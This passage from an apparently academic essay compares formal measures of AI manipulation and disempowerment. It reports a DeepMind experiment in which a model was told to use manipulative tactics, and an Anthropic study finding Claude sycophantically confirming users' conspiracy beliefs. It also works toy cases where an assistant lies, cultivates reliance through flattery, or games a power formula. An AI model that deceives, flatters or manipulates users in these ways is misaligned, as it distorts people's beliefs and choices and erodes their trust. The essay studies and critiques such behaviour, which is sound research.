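Assessing harm raises the problem of the reference case again, because it requires specifying how the person's beliefs and preferences would have developed without the system.

Kenton and colleagues propose calling a system's communication manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the communication bypassed their reasoning, put them in a faulty mental state, or threatened them with a penalty. Read literally, this definition would cover an AI system blackmailing the committee member, which most philosophers would call coercion. Kenton and colleagues accept that the definition may be too broad, since it could also cover a joke or a moving story, but for safety reasons they would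 rather know about all such cases. Klenk objects that such a broad definition obscures what manipulation is and gives designers too many requirements to meet.

The requirement that the system benefits also misses some cases. A language model can learn manipulative phrases by imitating text from the internet, even if its training never rewarded it for how people respond. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that examining a system's objective is often not enough, and that its training data must be considered too.

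### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured how often a language model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, how often people change their minds after talking to it. The study, from Google DeepMind, tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

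Participants first gave their opinion of a policy, divided an imaginary sum between two fictitious investment funds, or compared two fictitious food supplements. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it tried to persuade them to take one side. In half of these chats, the model had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, it had the same goal but no prescribed tactics, and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or staking their bonus payment on the funds they had chosen.

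The table covers people who started out on the opposite side from the cards or the model, and gives the share who switched.

| What participants did | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| Chatted with a model that had only the goal | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| Chatted with a model told to manipulate | 49% | 65% | 55% |

In public policy and finance, both kinds of chat changed significantly more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In health, only the model told to manipulate did better than the cards. Some people also acted on their new opinions. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative model staked some of their bonus on the funds they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who read cards.

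A measure of options would reveal little in the finance task. Everyone could divide the money however they liked, before and after the conversation, so the choice of which fund got the larger share had a capacity of 1 bit throughout. Effective empowerment would reveal hardly any more. If we treat each group's switching rate as the probability that one person switches, effective empowerment is 0.936 bits for those who read cards and 0.933 bits for those who talked to the manipulative model. The share who switched was nearly twice as high in the second group, but a 35% chance of switching is about as uncertain as a 65% chance.

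A change of opinion doesn't prove manipulation, because the model may have offered good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call this measure "persuasive efficacy". In the two-door example, it would show that the person followed the assistant, but not whether the assistant told the truth.

For their other measure, another language model read the public policy conversations and flagged uses of eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The instructions made these responses more than three times as common, but hardly any more people changed their minds about policy. People were somewhat less likely to adopt the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt,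 and more likely when it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

The tactics are also hard to identify. The language model that flagged them agreed with experts on about 95% of clear cases, but with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, agreement between experts and the model was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between experts and ordinary raters was slightly below zero. The rates of 30.3% and 8.8% are therefore rough, although the gap between them is large and in the expected direction.

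### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

In an experiment, researchers choose what people talk about and have to keep the stakes low. *Who's in Charge?* instead examines 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues call the distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions they study "situational disempowerment."

They state that this concerns outcomes, not capacities. In one of their examples, a person who values a forest but has little time asks an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misrepresents the person's view, the system has disempowered them, even though they could still have written their own.

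This is almost the reverse of the empowerment-change test. Sharma and colleagues think even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation, if they understand it and act on their own values. Neither measure can replace the other. If the assistant locks both doors and says so, the person's empowerment falls to zero, but they needn't be disempowered in Sharma and colleagues' sense. If it lies about the prize, the person keeps their full 1 bit of empowerment but has a false belief.

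Conversations rarely reveal people's real values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Conversations with a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality made up 0.076% of the total, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

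The ratings call for some caution. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and both models that rated the conversations were versions of Claude. Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that a human didn't rate "severe".

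In the conversations that could distort someone's view of reality, Claude most often agreed too readily with what the user already believed, for example that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them, and the user then built on its answer. Claude rarely made things up outright. In the two-door example, this is like a person who suspects the prize is on the left and asks the assistant to confirm it. The assistant's "yes" makes their choice more predictable whether or not they are right.

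Such agreement could also benefit the system in Kenton and colleagues' sense. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to disempower the user.

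Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people may not return to the conversation to report a regret, or may never realise that anything went wrong.

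## Can a different measure of power repair the test?

Channel capacity doesn't depend on what people believe or how they would act, so a spoken lie leaves it unchanged. A defender of the test could keep the comparison with a reference case and replace capacity with another measure of power. One candidate is goal-attainment power, which depends on the goals people would actually attain. Another is guaranteed value, the value a person can secure whatever the influencer says or does. The defender could also check whether the influence makes any particular goal harder to attain, instead of adding up options.

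### Counting the goals a person would attain

In the example with a prize behind one of two doors, suppose the person might have any of three goals: to win the prize, to open a door and not win it, or to stay as they are now. The last goal is on the list because Heitzig and Potham require every state, including the present one, to satisfy at least one possible goal. The person has already attained it. With ζ at 2 and no discount for delay, their power is therefore

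log₂ ( C(prize)² + C(no prize)² + 1 )

If the assistant says nothing, someone with either of the first two goals succeeds half the time, and power is log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits. If the assistant tells the truth and the person believes it, someone who wants the prize goes right, someone who doesn't goes left, and both succeed. Power is then log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the person believes the lie, both get the opposite of what they wanted, and power is log₂ 1 = 0.

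The truth therefore counts as a gain of 1 bit and the lie as a loss of 0.58 bits, and the assistant doesn't have to know which goal the person has. Neither capacity nor effective empowerment could distinguish the truth from the lie.

Goal-attainment power also gives better answers about the toy gun and Ulysses. Before the threat, the robber's victim could go on to 12 further states, 4 of them poor and 8 rich, which gives 3.58 bits of power. A victim who thinks the gun is real hands over the wallet whatever they want to do later, so only the 4 poor states are attainable and power falls to 2 bits. If Ulysses is free to steer, he heads for the rocks whatever he wanted before he heard the song, so he would attain only one of his nine possible goals, being wrecked, which gives 0 bits. With the ropes, he can go on to any of the other eight places, which gives 3 bits.

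This measure doesn't help with the committee member. She can attain sixteen outcomes both before and after the blackmail, so if every outcome is a goal and all goals count equally, she has 4 bits of power both times.

The list of goals also creates a problem in the prize example. Suppose the assistant locks the right-hand door, so that the person can only go left. The prize is now out of reach, but someone who wants to avoid it is certain to succeed. Power is log₂ (0 + 1 + 1) = 1 bit, which is 0.42 bits more than if the assistant had left the door unlocked. Removing "no prize" from the list fixes this, because locking the door then reduces power from 0.32 bits to zero. But whoever removes it is assuming that nobody would want to avoid the prize.

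The separation of truth from lie also depends on a correct model of the person. If r is the chance that they open the door the assistant names, power after a lie is

log₂ ( 1 + 2(1 − r)² )

which is higher than the 0.58 bits for silence whenever r is below one half. Suppose the assistant thinks the person distrusts it and will follow its advice only 20% of the time. By its calculation the truth would leave them with 0.11 bits and the lie with 1.19, so it lies. If it is right about the person, they will probably win the prize by doing the opposite of what it said, and arguably it has deceived nobody. If it is wrong and they trust it, they lose.

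Heitzig and Potham's model of behaviour includes how people adapt to what the assistant has done in the past, but it doesn't assume that people respond to the assistant's policy, because they can't see it. In the model, a person who has caught the assistant lying can therefore become more suspicious. The assistant still has to estimate how suspicious the person will become, and its own honesty depends on that estimate.

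Even with a perfect model, some lies pass the test. Suppose the school-leaver might want any of twenty jobs, four that she could reach through the factory and sixteen through a degree, and that she knows which route leads to which. Believing the lie about the factory reduces the jobs she can attain from twenty to sixteen, so her power falls from 4.32 bits to 4. A few years later, she has sixteen possible jobs instead of the four she would have had through the factory, and her power is 2 bits higher in each of those years. An assistant that adds up power over time, as Heitzig and Potham's does in a more elaborate way, would accept the small early loss and tell the lie.

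### What a person can secure whatever the adviser says

Guaranteed value depends on the worst the assistant could do, whereas goal-attainment power depends on what it is going to do. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) defines guaranteed value for an AI system that can only give advice. Oberman argues that people who get useful advice stop checking it, so their freedom to ignore the system may not make it safe. Someone who asks for driving directions every day may find after a year that they follow every turn and couldn't work out the route alone.

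In the model, ε is the person's reliance, meaning the share of the time that they do what the adviser says. If x is the present state and m the adviser's message, the chance of each possible next state x′ is

(1 − ε) · T₀(x′ | x) + ε · D(x′ | x, m)

where T₀ gives the chances if the person acts on their own and D gives them if the person follows the message. Reliance also changes from one round to the next:

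new ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η(m) · (1 − ε)

δ is how fast reliance fades, η(m) is how strongly the message builds it, and 1 − ε is how much further reliance can grow. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, a person who starts with no reliance reaches 10% after one message and 18.5% after two, and levels off at two thirds if the messages continue.

Guaranteed value is defined as

W(x, ε) = max over π, min over σ, of V(x, ε; π, σ)

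where π is the person's plan for the occasions when they act on their own, σ is the adviser's way of choosing messages, and V is how well things go for the person by the standard of what they want. The person picks the best plan they can, on the assumption that the adviser will send whatever messages are worst for them. The plan can't depend on the messages, and the definition holds ε fixed. Oberman presents the worst case as a way to put a number on Pettit's idea of domination.

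Suppose the person in the prize example wants the prize. On their own, they win half the time. If they follow the assistant with probability ε, the worst it can do is name the wrong door every time, so their guaranteed chance of winning is (1 − ε)/2. If they follow it 90% of the time, that chance is 5%.

The formula doesn't include what the adviser says. A person who relies on an adviser that has never been wrong has the same 5% guarantee as a person who relies on a liar. Oberman proves more generally that greater reliance never raises the guarantee, whatever the person wants. An adviser whom the person follows 90% of the time can do at least as much damage as one whom they follow 50% of the time, because it can imitate the less influential adviser by using its extra influence to recommend what the person was about to do anyway.

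The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might do. Oberman considers this assumption realistic for a language model, which can produce almost any text. It would not hold for a simple device that can only name the right door. With such a device, the guarantee would be (1 + ε)/2, and the person would be right to rely on it completely.

If the empowerment-change test used guaranteed value, it would count good advice as coercion as soon as people came to depend on it. Oberman's loss index avoids this by giving the adviser credit for what it actually does:

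loss = displacement + lost guarantee − benevolence credit

Displacement is how much worse the person's situation has become, measured by what they could achieve in it on their own. The lost guarantee is how much their reliance reduces what they can be sure of achieving from that situation. The benevolence credit is how much better the actual advice is than the worst possible advice.

In the prize example there is no displacement. With 90% reliance, the lost guarantee is 50 − 5 = 45 percentage points, whatever the assistant says. An honest assistant gives the person a 95% chance of the prize, since they follow it 90% of the time and guess right in half of the remaining cases. It earns a credit of 95 − 5 = 90 points, so the net loss is 45 − 90 = −45 points, which is a gain. A lying assistant earns no credit, so the net loss is 45 points.

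The index therefore separates the tip from the lie, but only because we assumed that the person wants the prize. It also uses what the person wanted at the start, so if the school-leaver wanted the factory job, the lie to her would count as a loss even if she later came to prefer her degree.

Oberman rejects empowerment for a closely related reason. The paper sets four conditions for a measure of power: it shouldn't require a guess about how likely different wants are, it should track control and not luck, it should be zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and subtracting one value from another should give a meaningful loss. Oberman judges that empowerment fails the last condition, because a loss in bits doesn't measure what people can still attain by their own standards. The assistant that locked the kitchen and opened two useless storerooms is an example. Oberman keeps empowerment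 only as a sanity check. The complaint is fair, but the loss index avoids it only by using the person's own wants.

### When it pays to make people dependent

An adviser can reduce what people are able to secure just because it earns more approval from those who depend on it, even if it has no plan to take control. In Oberman's example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task they value and an easy one they don't. Alone, they would always do the hard task. The adviser recommends the easy one, and can either give its most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that flatters the person and builds reliance. The flattering answer earns 0.1 less approval in that round and raises reliance by 1% of the remaining distance to its maximum. In each round, reliance itself adds ε to the adviser's approval.

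Suppose the adviser discounts later approval by 0.95 per round, reliance doesn't fade, and the person starts each session with none. Flattering them in the first round costs 0.1 at once and earns an extra 0.01 in every later round. In a session of n rounds the discounted gain is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

This comes to 0.097 for fifteen rounds, which is less than the cost, and 0.102 for sixteen, which is more. The adviser's best policy is therefore to cultivate reliance in a session of sixteen rounds but never in a session of fifteen.

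The switch is sharp, but its effect at sixteen rounds is modest. The adviser benefits from sending only one flattering message, and reliance reaches 1%. The danger is greater in long relationships. With the same numbers and no end to the session, the adviser flatters the person for 64 rounds, by which time reliance is about 47% and the person can secure only about 53% of the value they could have had alone. If the adviser discounts by 0.99 instead, reliance reaches about 90%. Oberman chose the parameters behind these figures for illustration, and nobody has measured how fast flattery builds reliance in real users. The example does show that the length of a relationship can change an adviser's incentives when nothing else about the adviser is different.

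The example is also a problem for any test that judges influence one act at a time. A message can build reliance while recommending what the person was already going to do, in which case it has no immediate effect on their behaviour or empowerment. Oberman therefore favours limits that the conversation can't change, such as a cap on reliance or short sessions after which the adviser's influence starts again from zero. The cap limits how much of the guarantee people can lose, and short enough sessions remove the adviser's reason to build reliance, but neither restores what the adviser has already steered people away from.

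The model deliberately simplifies how people respond to advice. It assumes they either follow it or act as if they hadn't heard it, which excludes someone who hears an odd route suggested, infers that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road. Oberman shows that people who reason this way can secure at least as much as the model allows them, but leaves open whether their guarantee also falls steadily as reliance grows. The model also assumes that reliance doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, although a person who has lost a few prizes would presumably stop listening. Finally, it holds the person's unaided ability constant, although a driver who always follows directions is surely forgetting the roads.

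One can extend guaranteed value from messages to actions, though Oberman doesn't. If an assistant unlocks a door and keeps the key, the person can't count on the room, so their guaranteed value doesn't rise until the assistant hands over the key. Likewise, the researcher without a lease can secure only one of her eight rooms, however easygoing the owner is. An armed robber lowers what the victim can secure. A robber with a toy gun does too if the victim obeys him, because obedience out of fear and obedience out of trust are the same in the model.

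The Sirens' song works like advice that Ulysses would always follow, so he can't guarantee his survival without ropes. With ropes he can, as long as the crew keeps its word. If the crew might do anything, he can't guarantee his survival even with ropes. The verdict depends on whether we assume the worst about only the Sirens or about the crew as well, and the definition doesn't specify which.

### Comparing one goal at a time

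Oberman's proof about reliance holds for every possible set of wants, so it doesn't require adding up gains and losses across goals. A rule called non-obstruction applies the same idea to influence in general. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2020 for deciding whether to switch on an AI system. The system is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if

V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off) for every goal g in S

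V_g is how well a person with goal g would do by that goal's standard, given their own abilities and how the system would behave. A gain on one goal can't make up for a loss on another.

This handles several of the cases that a total gets wrong. With silence as the reference case, the honest tip raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, both for someone who wants the prize and for someone who wants to avoid it, so it passes. The lie lowers both chances to zero, so it fails. Locking the right-hand door also fails because it makes the prize unattainable, even though it raised goal-attainment power. The blackmail fails because the committee member can no longer both vote against the project and keep her letters private. The lie to the school-leaver fails because she loses the four factory jobs, however many others she gains.

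Non-obstruction resembles London and Heidari's condition that for each of a person's best lives, one at least as good must remain. But non-obstruction also depends on what people would do, so it covers lies that leave every option open, and it needs no separate definition of manipulation. Turner sees it as a sign of manipulation when a person ends up in the same place whatever they originally wanted. For example, if everyone who asks an assistant about shoes leaves with blue ones, the assistant has obstructed those who came for another colour.

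An assistant that changes what people want can fail for the same reason. Suppose everyone who sets out to become a doctor would succeed, but after talking to an assistant 30% of them decide to study law. Their success rate at their original goal falls from 100% to 70%. Counting that against the assistant seems right if it wore them down. But the rate would fall just as much if the assistant had truthfully described the working hours and they had thought it over. Non-obstruction treats both cases the same, so a strict version would forbid most honest conversations about what to do with one's life.

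A lie with no bad results also passes, because the test measures only results. An assistant got the two neighbours to buy a boat by telling each that the other had paid, and afterwards they could reach eight places instead of four. If the eight include the original four, and a neighbour who wanted to keep the money could still have kept it, the lie made no goal on the list harder to attain.

Ordinary influence fails this rule too easily. For example, a colleague who books the last meeting room obstructs everyone else who wanted it. The rule is usable only if S leaves out some goals or if small losses don't count, so someone has to choose which goals to leave out or how large a loss must be to count. The ropes help Ulysses reach the eight places beyond the island but obstruct the goal of being wrecked, so they pass if S leaves out that goal and fail otherwise.

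The comparison with "off" has the usual weakness of a reference case. If somebody else was about to lock every door in the building, an assistant that locks them first obstructs nothing by this measure.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses non-obstruction alongside corrigibility, which it describes as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. Carey and Everitt define a formal version of corrigibility for shutdown instructions, and prove that a system that satisfies it preserves people's autonomy and doesn't harm its user. Corrigibility thus separately restricts how the system influences people, whereas non-obstruction detects harmful influence only through its effect on outcomes.

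### Raising power without changing what people want

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, their "principals", to guide, correct and control them. But such a model could raise its principals' power by changing what they want, for instance by persuading them to want things that are easy to get. Max Harms has separately tried to write a formula that rules this out.

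The formula measures power by how much better things go for a person when they act on their wants than when they act on somebody else's. Let v and v′ be two ways of scoring outcomes, drawn independently from a fixed list Q, and suppose that v′ is what the person really wants. Then

power = average v-score if they act on v − average v-score if they act on v′

The first term has the person act on v while really wanting v′, an odd setup meant to separate doing what someone asks from reading their mind. Suppose a woman is equally likely to want the kitchen or the library, and scores the room she wants as 1 and the other as 0. She asks an assistant to open a door. If it opens whichever door she asks for, the first term is 1, the second is ½ because v and v′ agree half the time, and her power is ½. If it ignores her request and opens the door she secretly wants, she always gets the right room,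 but both terms are ½ and her power is zero because her actions don't affect which door opens.

In the prize example, if Q contains only the wish to win the prize and the wish to avoid it, the formula gives 0 for silence, ½ for a truth that the person believes and −½ for a lie that they believe, so it also distinguishes the truth from the lie.

Q has to be fixed in advance. If Q were the assistant's actual estimate of the woman's wants, and she was certain to want the kitchen, v and v′ would always be the same and her power would be zero. The assistant could then raise her power to ½ by making her undecided between the two rooms. A fixed Q removes that incentive. But with a fixed Q, her power also stays the same if the assistant changes what she wants, so the formula does not discourage brainwashing.

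Harms therefore multiplied the gain in power by a penalty for changed wants:

score = (power with the assistant − power if it does nothing) × similarity

Similarity is 1 if the person probably wants what they would have wanted had the assistant done nothing, and close to 0 if they want something entirely different. Suppose an assistant can add 3 units of power and leave a person's wants alone, or add 10 and reduce similarity to 0.2. Multiplying added power by similarity gives scores of 3 and 2, so the assistant leaves the person's wants alone. But if changing their wants would add 20 units, that option scores 4 and the assistant chooses it. A large enough gain in power outweighs the harm, as it does with Heitzig and Potham's proposed penalty on false beliefs.

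The penalty also applies to changes of mind that people welcome. A good philosophy course changes what its students want, and Harms acknowledges that the formula would discourage an assistant from teaching one. The penalty would also make it hard for the assistant to protect someone from a propagandist. The propagandist would succeed if the assistant did nothing, so preserving the person's original wants counts as changing them. Harms also suggests a measure of manipulation that rises when a person loses power or when their wants change, so a locked door would count as manipulation even if the person's wants stayed the same.

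A more serious flaw led Harms to abandon the formula, though not the broader aim. Because the second term is subtracted, an assistant can raise the result by lowering that term. Suppose the assistant in the example can read the woman's mind and has a cellar, which she would score at −1 whatever else she wanted. When her request doesn't match her real wish, the assistant opens the door she asks for. When the two match, it locks her in the cellar. The first term is 0, the average of 1 and −1, and the second is always −1, so her power under the formula is 1, twice the figure for the obedient assistant. In real life, people's requests nearly always match their wishes, so she would nearly always end up in the cellar.

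### The measures side by side

The table applies four of these measures to six cases. The unlocked doors are the two that the assistant opens in the original hallway, the robber's gun is real, and the ropes are those Ulysses asks for. The honest tip and the lie are both about the prize, and the empowering lie is about the factory. The person believes the tip and the lies, except that the guaranteed values for the prize assume 90% reliance. "C" marks a verdict calculated under the assumptions given earlier, and "A" marks one based on argument.

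| Case | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power | Guaranteed value | Non-obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked doors | Up 1 bit (C) | Up 1 bit (C) | Up if the person gets the keys (A) | Passes (C) |
| Robbery | Down 1.26 bits (C) | Down 1.58 bits (C) | Down (A) | Fails (C) |
| Requested ropes | Down 0.17 bits at a long horizon (C) | Up 3 bits (C) | Up for survival, if the crew keeps its word (A) | Passes only if being wrecked is not a listed goal (C) |
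| Honest tip | No change (C) | Up 1 bit (C) | Down from 50% to 5%, though the loss index shows a gain (C) | Passes (C) |
| Lie | No change (C) | Down 0.58 bits (C) | Down from 50% to 5%, and the loss index shows a loss (C) | Fails (C) |
| Empowering lie | Up 2 bits after some years (C) | Down 0.32 bits at first, up 2 bits later (C) | Down as she relies on the assistant more (A) | Fails (C) |
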